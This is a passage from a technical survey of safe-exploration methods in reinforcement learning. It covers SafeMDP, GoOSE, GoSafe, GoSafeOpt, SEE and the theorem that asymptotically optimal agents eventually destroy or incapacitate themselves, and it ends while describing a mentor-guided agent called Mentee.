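| No safety condition | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |
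| No expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

The experiment shows that neither condition can replace the other. The version without the safety condition still required a way back, but this didn't help because every point on a flat map has one. The version without the return condition never tried to climb a steep slope, but it still got stuck.

The rover experiment is much weaker evidence for the theorem, because the rover didn't run the algorithm that the theorem describes. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 instead of using the theoretical value. By their formula, the intervals then extend only about 1.4 standard deviations on each side of the prediction. Even if the model is correct, a move that just passes the test has about an 8 per cent chance of being steeper than 25 degrees, although the 5-degree margin gives some protection. They say this choice aims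 for safety in each round, not over the whole run, so the risk can build up as it does in Moldovan and Abbeel's method. The rover also used the Gaussian process directly to certify moves, without the Lipschitz rule.

Turchetta and colleagues say they had to tune the settings of the Gaussian process to make the rover both safe and reasonably thorough. One reviewer asked how anyone would choose these values for terrain whose heights are unknown, and how much safety depends on getting them right. Reviewers also regretted the lack of a comparison with Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, which addresses essentially the same task. SafeMDP should need much less computation, since it looks for routes in a graph, while the older method solves a large linear program at every step. But the experiment doesn't show how much ground each would cover at the same level of risk.

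### Certifying only what the task needs

SafeMDP is designed to learn about all safely reachable states, but most tasks require only some of them. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) to avoid unnecessary exploration. An algorithm that ignores safety proposes a state, and the agent visits it if GoOSE has already certified the state and a safe route there and back. Otherwise, GoOSE takes measurements at permitted states that could help determine whether the proposed state meets these conditions. It continues until it can approve the state or rule it out, in which case the other algorithm proposes a new one.

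Suppose the robot on the seven-place line has to deliver a parcel to place 2. GoOSE sends the robot there once the measurements at place 1 have certified place 2. If its measurements are noisy, SafeMDP might keep measuring at places 1 and 2 to try to certify places beyond them.

GoOSE keeps a second, optimistic set to rule out proposals. It builds this set with the same three conditions, but uses the upper end of each interval minus ε instead of the lower end. If a state isn't in this set, the agent couldn't certify it even if *r* turned out to be as high as the data allow, so further measurements would be wasted.

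GoOSE also expands the permitted set as far as it can after each measurement, whereas SafeMDP adds only states one action away. In a corridor of *m* states where the existing data are already enough to certify each state from the one before, SafeMDP needs *m* − 1 rounds to permit them all and GoOSE needs one.

GoOSE's safety guarantee and worst-case number of measurements have the same form as SafeMDP's. GoOSE takes that many measurements only if the task requires it to explore everything.

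In simulations on 16 sites on Mars, the rover had to find a safe path to a given destination. Turchetta and colleagues report that GoOSE needed 30.0 per cent as many measurements as SafeMDP to find its first path, with 12.7 per cent of the exploration cost and 37.8 per cent of the computing time per round. This is as expected, since SafeMDP can't direct its exploration towards a destination. SEO, an algorithm by Wachi and colleagues, is a more useful comparison because it takes the task into account. It needed 38.4 per cent as many measurements as SafeMDP and 0.7 per cent of the exploration cost, but over five times the computing time. Unlike GoOSE, it isn't guaranteed to find a safe path if one exists.

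However, these simulations hardly test the return condition. The constraint limits how steep a move can be, uphill or downhill, so the rover can safely reverse any safe move and always has a way back. (As printed, the constraint requires the absolute value of the slope to exceed a negative number, which is always true, so a minus sign is presumably missing.) The rover also had more prior information than safe exploration alone would give it, because Turchetta and colleagues tuned the model for each site with 1,000 noisy height measurements from random locations. They suggest that satellite images could supply such data, which is reasonable for Mars but not for every environment.

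### When the moves are unknown or uncertain

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Biyik, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) also assumes deterministic transitions, but it doesn't assume that the agent knows where its actions lead. It relies on Lipschitz continuity to keep the agent out of unsafe states. For example, suppose "forward" moves a robot one metre from its current position, and this distance changes by at most 0.1 metres for each metre between starting points. Two metres further on, "forward" must move the robot between 0.8 and 1.2 metres, so the robot can check whether everywhere it might end up is safe. The guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability, but Turchetta and colleagues point out that it requires observations without noise.

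Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) describes a group of methods, including SafeMDP, that get critical safety knowledge from similarities between state-action pairs. An agent that has never seen anything like a one-way step has no data from which to predict one.

If an action can have several outcomes, a fixed route home is not enough, and the agent needs a policy that handles every possible outcome. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain study the related question of whether any safe policy exists from a given state. They prove that TarjanSafe, the most effective algorithm in earlier work, can take exponential time in the worst case, although it does well on its benchmarks.

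In many real systems, no policy is certain to get back. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) considers a solar-powered rover that suffers random faults. The number of faults over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, which has no upper limit, so there is always a small chance that faults will exceed any fixed safety margin. The rover could never set off if the return condition required certainty. The paper's method instead searches for the policy most likely to reach a safe region.

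The induction behind Lemma 2 also depends on safety certificates remaining valid. If a place on the only route home becomes unsafe while the robot is beyond it, the robot is stranded, even though it met every condition on the way out. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* extends SafeMDP to safety functions that vary over time and limits the probability of entering unsafe states.

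### What the state leaves out

All of these methods define return in terms of the model's states, so, as with resets, they account for damage only if the state includes it. In the rover experiments, a state is essentially a position on the map. A rover that returns to a square is therefore in the same state as before, even if it bent a wheel or crushed an instrument on the way.

A bent wheel may affect how the rover moves. The rover might no longer be able to climb a 25-degree slope, which would make the route home that SafeMDP certified earlier impassable. Position and action would then no longer determine what happens next, so an assumption of the theorem would be false and the guarantee would fail even for the rover's position. The crushed instrument doesn't affect how the rover moves, so the theorem's assumptions and conclusions all remain true even though the instrument is broken.

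The safety function can prevent some of this damage. If *r* includes the distance to the nearest instrument, the threshold keeps the rover away from that instrument. But someone has to know in advance that the instrument matters and give the rover a way to measure the distance. And because *r* depends only on the current state, it can't represent damage that builds up over many journeys unless the state records it.

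The obvious remedy is to include more information in the state, and this works well for some things. Suppose a robot's battery holds enough charge for ten moves and the only charger is at the dock. If a state consists of the robot's position and its charge, the return condition keeps the robot within five moves of the dock. The robot can reach its original state again by going back to the dock and recharging.

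Wear is different because nothing restores it. If the state includes the total distance that the wheels have travelled, every move prevents the robot from returning to any earlier state, so SafeMDP doesn't permit it to move at all. The same happens if the state includes the date, or tracks in the sand. A state that describes the whole world never recurs. The theorem still holds for a seed that contains only the present state, but the safely reachable set is then just the seed, and even standing still would take the agent outside it.

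So the designer has to treat many different conditions of the world as one state. For wheel wear, she might use two levels, below and above 1,000 kilometres. The robot can then drive out and back without changing its recorded level of wear, and SafeMDP permits this. But an action that usually leaves the level unchanged will eventually raise it permanently, even when taken from the same recorded state. The dynamics are therefore no longer deterministic, and the agent can't tell from its state which journey it won't be able to undo.

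## GoSafe and SEE, which relax the return condition

On the seven-place line, SafeMDP keeps the robot from rolling down to place 3, because the only move out of it leads to place 4, which is unsafe. Suppose the robot could also stay at place 3. SafeMDP would still exclude place 3, because the robot can't climb back up the step. But the robot could now remain there above the safety threshold indefinitely, so the one-way move would be safe.

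"Harm" here means only that *r* falls below *h*. If *r* also measured reward, place 3 would still be a trap, as in the SafeOpt example.

### Sets that can be kept safe forever

An agent can stay safe forever within a set of states if every state in it has *r* ≥ *h* and at least one action that leads to a state in the same set. Control theorists call such a set control invariant. An algorithm can find the largest one by starting with all the certified-safe states and deleting every state whose actions all lead outside the set. These deletions may leave other states without an action that stays in the set, so the algorithm repeats the step until nothing changes.

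After the robot has measured places 1 and 2, the certified-safe states are places 1 to 3. Without the "stay" action, the procedure deletes place 3 and keeps places 1 and 2, because the robot can move back and forth between them. With the "stay" action, it keeps all three. SafeMDP's return operator instead starts from the permitted set and adds states that lead back to it, and it never adds place 3. If the agent can remain in the permitted set, it can also stay safe forever from any returnable state by going back and remaining there. The reverse is false, because with the "stay" action the agent can stay safe forever at place 3 but cannot return from it.

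Under the weaker condition, the robot can even discover a way back that it couldn't certify at the start. On the one-way ring of six places, SafeMDP never lets the robot leave its starting place, because it can't certify the far side. If the robot can stop anywhere, the weaker condition lets it drive to the next place. There it measures 1, which certifies the far side, so it can complete the lap.

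On the seven-place line, the same freedom leaves the robot stuck at place 3, where it can learn nothing more. Which outcome occurs depends on places the robot hasn't measured. GoSafe and SEE avoid the problem by letting someone restart the system between runs.

### Switching to a backup policy

SafeOpt can't get from setting 1 to the better settings 5 to 7 because setting 4 is unsafe. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) points out that SafeOpt treats each test as a black box. It picks a setting, waits, and reads off the result. But a robot takes time to reach a dangerous state, so someone watching it can step in. GoSafe therefore tries settings that it can't certify as safe and switches to one known to be safe if the robot gets too close to danger.

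Suppose the seven settings are controllers for a robot arm that works near a wall. GoSafe could test setting 7 directly. If the arm approaches the wall, GoSafe switches to setting 1, provided setting 1 is known to keep the arm off the wall from there. If the run ends without a switch, setting 7 was safe, and GoSafe can explore its neighbours.

To know when a switch will work, GoSafe has to learn about the states of the system as well as the settings. It goes through three stages:

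1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state until it has explored the first safe region of settings.
2. It tests known settings from other starting states, and uses a Lipschitz rule to certify pairs of a setting and a starting state. Each certified pair supplies a backup policy for that state.
3. It tests an uncertified setting and watches the state. If the state reaches the border of the region for which it has backups, it switches to one of them.

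Whenever the third stage finds a new safe setting, GoSafe repeats the first two stages around it. It also keeps a list of the settings whose runs it interrupted, since those runs might not have failed if they had continued. If it later learns backups for the state where it interrupted a run, it may try that setting again.

The second stage is slow because it has to cover the state space, which makes GoSafe impractical beyond about three state dimensions. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removes this stage. If a run with setting *a* was safe from start to finish, *a* is a valid backup for every state along the way, because what happens after a given state doesn't depend on how the system got there. GoSafeOpt stores these states with *a* as their backup, so each safe run adds many backups without further experiments.

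During a risky test, GoSafeOpt lets the run continue from state *x* only if it has stored some setting *a* and state *x*ₛ for which

ℓ(*a*) ≥ *L*ₓ · ( *d*(*x*, *x*ₛ) + *m* )

Here ℓ(*a*) is the lower bound on the safety value over a whole run with *a*, and the threshold is 0. *L*ₓ is the most the safety value can change per unit of distance between states, and *m* is the farthest the system can move between two measurements.

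Suppose setting 1 is certain to keep the arm 10 cm from the wall, *L*ₓ is 2 and *m* is 1 cm. The test may continue while the arm is within 4 cm of a state that setting 1 has passed through. By the next measurement the arm may be 5 cm away, which triggers the switch to setting 1. Because *m* allows for this extra 1 cm, setting 1 is still certain not to hit the wall (10 − 2 × 5 = 0).

### When the search finds the best setting

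Both methods keep every run safe with probability at least 1 − δ, under assumptions similar to SafeOpt's plus a few about the system. Whether they find the best safe setting depends on where that setting takes the system. Baumann and colleagues prove that GoSafe finds it, to within ε, if the setting's run never touches the border of the largest region for which GoSafe can learn backups. If a setting briefly swings the arm outside that region, GoSafe will interrupt it every time, even if the setting is safe.

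GoSafeOpt can reach the best setting through an uncertified intermediate one, provided that the intermediate setting's whole run stays close enough to stored states and SafeOpt's local steps lead from it to the best setting. Sukhija and colleagues argue that this often holds in practice because good settings tend to visit states similar to those visited by other safe settings. That is plausible for an arm that follows a fixed path, but less so where the best solution takes a different route.

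These methods can cross gaps between settings but not between states. If the numbers 1 to 7 stand for places on a floor, a backup policy can't help a robot drive through place 4, because being there already violates the safety constraint.

The search also fails if it runs risky tests before it has enough backups. In a one-dimensional simulation with two safe regions, GoSafeOpt got stuck at a poor setting when it alternated a single local test with up to ten risky ones.

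### A pendulum and a robot arm

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. GoSafe tuned two parameters of the controller that had to keep the pole upright, and the pole never dropped during the experiment. The first stage took 20 runs and the second took 100. In the third stage, GoSafe interrupted most of its tests but eventually found a second safe region, which contained a slightly better controller than any in the first region.

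A competing method, which discourages unsafe tests without forbidding them, found a similar controller in only 28 tests in one trial and 18 in another, but it dropped the pole 10 and 7 times respectively. GoSafe's caution therefore required over a hundred extra runs for a small improvement over SafeOpt, so it is worthwhile only where a failure is expensive.

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, whose state has six dimensions in these tasks. In one simulated task, they ran the algorithm 20 times, with 200 tests per run. It came within 0.007 of the best value found by exhaustive search, while SafeOpt barely improved on its starting point. About 99.9 per cent of GoSafeOpt's 4,000 tests were safe. The roughly four failures came from ordinary SafeOpt steps in the newly found region, not from the risky tests with a backup.

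On the real arm, GoSafeOpt tuned three stiffness parameters for following a path beside a wall. In three trials of 50 tests each, it never violated the constraint and found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt did. In two of the three directions, it chose the highest stiffness allowed, 20 per cent above the manufacturer's.

That makes 150 tests without a failure. If every test had an independent 2 per cent chance of hitting the wall, a clean record would still occur about 5 per cent of the time, so the data can't rule out a risk of that size. The intervals also had a fixed width of three standard deviations instead of the theoretical width. Sukhija and colleagues chose other constants using a simulator and preliminary tests on the arm, and they acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to verify in practice.

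### What recovery requires of the system

The method works only if trouble develops slowly enough to notice. An arm that drifts towards a wall meets this condition, but a fuse that blows without warning does not. The user also has to know *m*, the limit on how far the system can move between measurements, which Sukhija and colleagues admit can be hard to estimate.

As with SafeMDP, the measured state must also include everything that affects what happens next. If it includes only position and speed, a backup that worked with cold motors may fail from the same position and speed once the motors are hot and weaker.

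GoSafeOpt's theorem also requires harm to depend on the worst single moment of a run, so it doesn't cover limits on accumulated harm. For example, if a run may cause at most 10 units of wear, the setting under test might cause 6 before the switch and the backup another 5. Each amount is within the limit, but the total is 11.

The theory also assumes that runs last forever, but real runs end. If an earlier run with setting 1 passed through a state one second before it ended, that run shows only that setting 1 is safe from that state for one second. A test that switches to setting 1 near that state may have eight seconds left, and the earlier run gives no evidence about the last seven.

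Finally, every run has to start from the same known state. Someone returns the arm to that state before each test, so a backup policy doesn't have to. GoSafe thus replaces the return condition within a run with a reset between runs.

### Unknown dynamics and the feasible zone

In SafeMDP, the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study the opposite case. In their method, SEE (safe equilibrium exploration), the agent knows which states violate the constraint but not exactly where its actions lead.

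Earlier work on this problem often kept some form of the return condition. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues learned a region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller brings the system back to a resting point, and enlarged it as the data improved their model. In 2018, Koller and colleagues used predictive control in which each short plan must end in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the system safe. If the agent can't find a new plan, it finishes the old one and switches to that controller.

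SEE requires only that the agent can stay safe. Its uncertain model gives a list of possible next states for each action in each state, and the true next state must be on the list. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs with two properties:

- Every state in it satisfies the constraint.
- Every next state on a pair's list has at least one action in the zone.

An agent can stay safe in this zone forever without knowing which of the listed outcomes will occur. The second property is harder to satisfy when more outcomes are listed, so a vaguer model gives a smaller zone.

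SEE alternates between two steps. It first computes the largest feasible zone under the current model. Then it tries every action in the zone, replaces each list there with the outcome it observed, and uses these observations to shorten the lists outside the zone. Shorter lists can enlarge the zone but never shrink it, and a larger zone makes more data available.

Suppose the seven-place floor is level, and it's uncertain whether the robot's brakes will hold at place 3. The list for "stay" there contains places 2, 3 and 4. Place 4 is unsafe, so this action isn't in the zone. A test has shown that "stay" at place 2 keeps the robot at place 2. If the next places can differ by at most 1.5 units for each unit between the starting places, then "stay" at place 3 can't lead to place 4. SEE deletes place 4 from the list and adds "stay" at place 3 to the zone.

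The process stops at what Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium, where the zone is the largest the model allows and data from the zone can't shorten the lists any further. With finitely many states and actions, SEE reaches it in finitely many rounds. The final zone may still be smaller than the one an agent with perfect knowledge could use.

To find the largest zone, SEE works out how soon the agent could be forced into a violation. It gives each pair a value *G*, which is γᴺ if the worst outcomes on the lists can force a violation after *N* steps even when the agent chooses its later actions as well as possible. *G* satisfies

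*G*(*s*, *a*) = γ · max over *s′* on the list of ( min over *a′* of *G*(*s′*, *a′*) )

when *s* satisfies the constraint, and it is 1 when *s* doesn't. With γ = 0.9, a pair that can lead to a violation in three steps has a value of about 0.73. The zone consists of the pairs with a value of 0, from which the agent can always avoid a violation.

### Deleting impossible outcomes

Shortening the lists as far as possible is harder. An outcome should stay on its list only if there is a way to assign one outcome to every state-action pair that includes it and obeys the Lipschitz limit everywhere.

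Yang and colleagues turn this into a problem about graphs. Each possible outcome of each pair is a point, and a line joins two points if they belong to different pairs and are compatible with the limit. A complete account of the world is then a clique, a group of points that are all joined to each other, with one point for each pair. Finding out whether a graph has a clique of a given size is a famous NP-hard problem. (Strictly, their argument shows only that SEE's problem is equivalent to finding cliques in graphs of this special type, and they don't prove that these graphs are among the hard ones.)

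SEE therefore uses a simpler test. It deletes an outcome if another pair's list contains nothing compatible with it. Every outcome it deletes is impossible, so it never deletes the true one. It may leave impossible outcomes on the lists, which makes the zone smaller than necessary but no less safe.

Even this test is slow, because its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of pairs times the cube of the length of the longest outcome list. The simplest experiment has 6,355 pairs with up to 13 outcomes each, so the formula gives about 560 trillion operations.

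### Three simulated control tasks

Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three simulated systems and report no constraint violations. The systems were a double integrator, which is an object on a line whose acceleration the agent controls, a pendulum that has to stay within limits on angle and speed, and a unicycle that has to avoid a rectangular obstacle.

| Task | Rounds until SEE stopped | Share of the largest zone possible with perfect knowledge |
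|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle | 10 | 96% |

The SEE paper offers two explanations for the pendulum result. The equilibrium itself may be smaller than the zone available with perfect knowledge, or the simplified test may have left too many outcomes on the lists.

The absence of violations is weak evidence about real machines. In the double-integrator task, each initial list contained all the states within a certain distance of the true next state, so the central assumption held by construction. A designer who doesn't know the dynamics can't build such lists. Yang and colleagues suggest building the lists instead from a range of plausible masses and friction values, or from a statistical model fitted to earlier data.

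SEE also needs a non-empty zone to start from, much as SafeOpt needs a safe seed. For the double integrator, SEE was given the exact dynamics near the resting point. When it was given them only at the resting point, it stopped after one round with 0.04 per cent of the possible zone.

The Lipschitz limit matters just as much. Its true value for the double integrator is 1.73. SEE still found the whole zone with a limit of 1.90, but with 2.00 it found only about 1 per cent of it. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the result is reasonable, without going below the true value. But a user who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop, and a zone that suddenly grows may mean that the estimate is now too low.

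One-way moves make this mistake especially likely. If the step between places 2 and 3 is restored, "back" takes the robot from place 2 to place 1 but leaves it at place 3 if it starts there. The starting places are one unit apart and the resulting places are two units apart, so a limit of 1.5 is too low. With that limit, SEE would wrongly infer that the robot can climb the step and would delete the true outcome from the list. Data from places 1 and 2 alone would not reveal the error.

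Because SEE goes through every state and action, it suits only small, discrete problems. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) addresses larger ones with a learned probabilistic model of the dynamics. The agent plans optimistically about what it doesn't know when it looks for useful experience, and pessimistically when it checks the constraints. Under regularity assumptions, the method guarantees safety during learning and a near-optimal policy in finite time. The paper also gives a practical version that can learn from camera images, and reports that it explored safely in standard simulated benchmarks.

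### Restarts in place of returns

To collect data for SEE, Yang and colleagues also assume that they can start each run in any state, although the agent can't stop a run early to escape a violation. This lets the agent try every action in the zone, even if no path connects one part of the zone to another.

Without restarts, the feasible zone would still keep the agent safe, but SEE would no longer be guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. A robot that rolled down to place 3 before it had finished testing places 1 and 2 could never collect the missing data. To be sure of learning everything in the zone, it would have to delay each one-way move until it had nothing left to learn in the places it could not return to, or avoid such moves altogether, as SafeMDP does.

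## What full exploration does in a world with traps

SafeMDP and SEE leave parts of the world unexplored when they can't rule out harm there. Other theorists have aimed for an agent that eventually acts optimally in any environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that such an agent has to explore so thoroughly that, under one mild assumption, it eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to destroy itself.

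### Acting optimally in the end

The environments in this work are far more general than MDPs. What happens next may depend on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, so the agent may never be in the same situation twice. Nobody resets the agent, either. The environment only has to be computable, meaning that a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, with more weight on earlier ones, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

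Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for such an agent. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

*V*\*(*hₜ*) − *V*^π(*hₜ*) → 0 with probability 1

Here *hₜ* is the history the agent's own actions have produced by step *t*, *V*^π is the value of its policy from there, and *V*\* is the highest value any policy could have from there. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap between *V*\* and *V*^π over the first *t* steps approaches zero as *t* grows. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time it spends on them shrinks toward zero.

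Both standards measure the agent's performance from its current position, like the regret calculated from the agent's own state, so a robot stuck at the foot of the stairs again counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem and consider it unavoidable for learning in non-ergodic environments.

The standards are therefore much easier to meet than sublinear regret, which requires the agent to do nearly as well as it could have done from the start. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves sublinear regret for its agent only under the further assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes, so that guarantee doesn't cover worlds with traps. Cohen and colleagues show that meeting even the easier standards is dangerous in such worlds.

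### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

The theorem requires that the agent's value in the true environment not come arbitrarily close to 1 as time goes on, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, but not for nearly all of the time that matters for its value. The robot's building violates this assumption because sorting letters earns a reward of 1 at every step. If sorting earned 0.8 instead, the building would satisfy it.

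An event is *accessible infinitely often* if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring and, each time, following the same computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. By Theorem 1, if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in an environment without a heaven, then for every event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

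Suppose letters are now worth 0.8 and the event is "the robot goes down the stairs". While the robot is upstairs, it can reach the foot of the stairs within two moves, so the event stays accessible until it happens. The theorem therefore implies that a strongly asymptotically optimal robot goes down the stairs with probability 1. From then on it earns 0 per step instead of 0.8, but it is still asymptotically optimal.

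Cohen and colleagues are mainly interested in the event "the agent is destroyed". They deliberately don't define destruction, because the theorem only requires that some definition exist. For example, the event could be the set of all histories in which a particular person would agree that the agent had been destroyed. If the event becomes inaccessible without having happened, they call the agent incapacitated.

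### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof uses imaginary worlds in which one more attempt brings a higher reward. Suppose the robot earns 0.8 per step and has pressed a red button twice without any benefit. A second world is identical so far, but there the third press brings a reward of 1 at every step forever. A robot that never presses the button again sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world, its value stays at 0.8 forever when it could be 1, so it fails both standards there.

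An asymptotically optimal agent has to succeed in every computable environment, including that one, so it must press the button a third time. If nothing happens, the same argument applies to the fourth press, and so on.

The general version, the Try Everything Lemma, replaces the button with any computable policy, followed for any number of steps from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The agent must do this infinitely often. The imaginary world is always computable, because a program can copy the true world, count the attempts and then give high reward. The No Heaven assumption ensures that there is a gap, since an agent that already earned almost 1 would have nothing to gain from another attempt.

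If each attempt causes the event with probability at least ε, the probability that it still hasn't happened after *n* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000, and the probability that the event never happens in infinitely many attempts is zero.

The agent makes these attempts even when it thinks they are unlikely to pay off. Cohen and colleagues say that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to settle the question.

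For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. The event happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning that the opportunity no longer recurs in a fixed share of all steps. Suppose a door to the stairs opens only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The share of steps at which it is open shrinks toward zero, so a weakly optimal robot might never go through, though a strongly optimal one eventually would. If the door is always open, both robots eventually go through.

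### Which agents the theorem covers

If no agent met these standards, the theorem would apply to nothing. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal for any computable discount function, because it would have to stop exploring in some worlds and continue in others that look the same. Random choice avoids this problem, since an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* explores less and less often but never stops.

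Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that succeed:

- Thompson sampling draws one world at random from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that world for a while, and then draws again.
- BayesExp explores in long bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, which shrinks over time.
- Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon stays bounded, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019).

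According to the 2020 paper, all three try everything even in worlds with a heaven, so they end up destroyed or incapacitated there too. (The paper describes Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues prove something a little different, that the *expected* gap approaches zero, and neither property implies the other in general.)

"Incapacitated" is harder to interpret. If the robot locked the door to the stairs and destroyed the key, it could no longer go downstairs, but it would have lost nothing it needed. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent in the real world could use almost anything to destroy itself, as a person could use a pen, so an agent with no means of doing so must have lost most of its abilities. They accept that this doesn't hold for a chess program. The argument is plausible, but it is an interpretation and not part of the proof.

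The formal definition requires a fixed probability ε, so an event becomes inaccessible if the agent's best chance of causing it keeps shrinking towards zero. An agent that steadily improved its own safeguards could therefore, in principle, meet the definition unharmed. But it would have to survive its experiments while the safeguards were still weak, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent would come to harm before they were strong enough.

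The theorem also sets no limit on how long the agent can go before it comes to harm. If the agent makes one dangerous attempt every million steps, with a 1 per cent risk each time, it survives for 100 million steps on average. A machine with a shorter working life might never come to harm.

### Agents that give up universal optimality

The argument depends on the phrase "every computable environment". One reader of *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a blog post about the paper, objected in the comments that he knows the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so he doesn't need to explore so exhaustively. The post's author replied that the reader is only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic uncertainties still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction.

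Both have a point. An agent that rules out most worlds in advance doesn't have to test them. SafeMDP, for example, assumes that the safety function can't change faster than a known rate, so it never needs to enter a crater to check for a heaven at the bottom. Another commenter pointed out that people can safely try new foods because they are unsure only about the taste and are confident that the food isn't poisonous. This works to the extent that their confidence is justified, which depends on prior knowledge rather than exploration.

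An agent can also keep every computable world in its beliefs and simply maximise expected reward. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, does this with a prior that favours simple worlds. It may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile, so it isn't asymptotically optimal and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

An example from Cohen and colleagues shows how this happens. Action 0 always earns 0.5. Action 1 earns 0 until some unknown step *i* and 1 from then on, or it earns 0 forever. The agent gives "forever" a prior probability of 1/2 and divides the rest among the possible values of *i*, with most weight on early ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at the first step has an expected value of about 0.59 (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5), compared with 0.5 for always taking action 0. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0, the probability of "forever" rises to 102/103.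 Another attempt then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 starts earning 1 at step 150, the agent still earns only 0.5 per step from then on.

Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable behaviour, given what happens to agents that keep exploring. However, how well the agent does then depends on its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a "dogmatic" prior that gives a high probability to a world where any departure from one chosen policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. An agent with this prior follows the chosen policy to avoid that penalty, even if the policy is bad, and because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that the penalty doesn't exist. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy for such failures, but that restores the exploration that the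 theorem shows to be dangerous.

In the same comments, Wei Dai asked why the paper didn't just recommend Bayesian agents. The author answered that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, so Bayes-optimality alone doesn't ensure that an agent will balance learning and safety well. He preferred to have someone guide the agent to places where the trade-off is less severe.

### Mentee

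The 2020 paper also introduces an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs, but sometimes it lets the mentor choose. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert at the task, but must be trusted to avoid the harm that reckless exploration might cause. Unlike a supervisor who blocks dangerous actions, the mentor only has to act safely, not recognise danger in the agent's plans.

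Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more. It measures learning in terms of how much its beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy would change. If it considers two worlds equally likely and finds out which one is real, for example, it gains one bit of information. Its probability of deferring is

sum over *m* ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ *k* < *m* of [ 1/(*m*²(*m* + 1)) ] · min( 1, (η/*m*) · *I*(*m*, *k*) )

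where *I*(*m*, *k*) is the information that Mentee expected, *k* steps ago, to gain from *m* steps under the mentor, and η is a constant. The weights add up to 1, so the total is a valid probability. With η = 0.1, the term for a single step reaches its maximum of 1/2 if Mentee expects to gain ten bits or more, and it is 0.05 if Mentee expects to gain one bit. Longer periods count for less, but they have to be included because some facts come to light only after many consecutive steps.

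Cohen and colleagues prove two results, assuming that the agent's horizon doesn't keep growing and that its prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy:

- The probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero.
- In the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's.

The first result holds because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If it kept deferring with a probability above some fixed level, it would gain an infinite amount. The second result holds because Mentee eventually predicts accurately what would happen under the mentor's policy and under its own. If the mentor's policy were better, Mentee would see this and switch.

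Neither result guarantees that Mentee avoids traps. Cohen and colleagues write that there is "no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole", because Mentee might generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. Like asymptotic optimality, the second guarantee would still hold after such a failure, because it compares Mentee with what the mentor could achieve *from Mentee's position*. Mentee's deliberate exploration, however, is as safe as the mentor.

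### A grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues compared Mentee with the three asymptotically optimal agents on a 10 × 10 grid. Each square had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor had the locations of the traps and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The agents started with the kinds of square but not their locations, and planned six steps ahead with a tree search.

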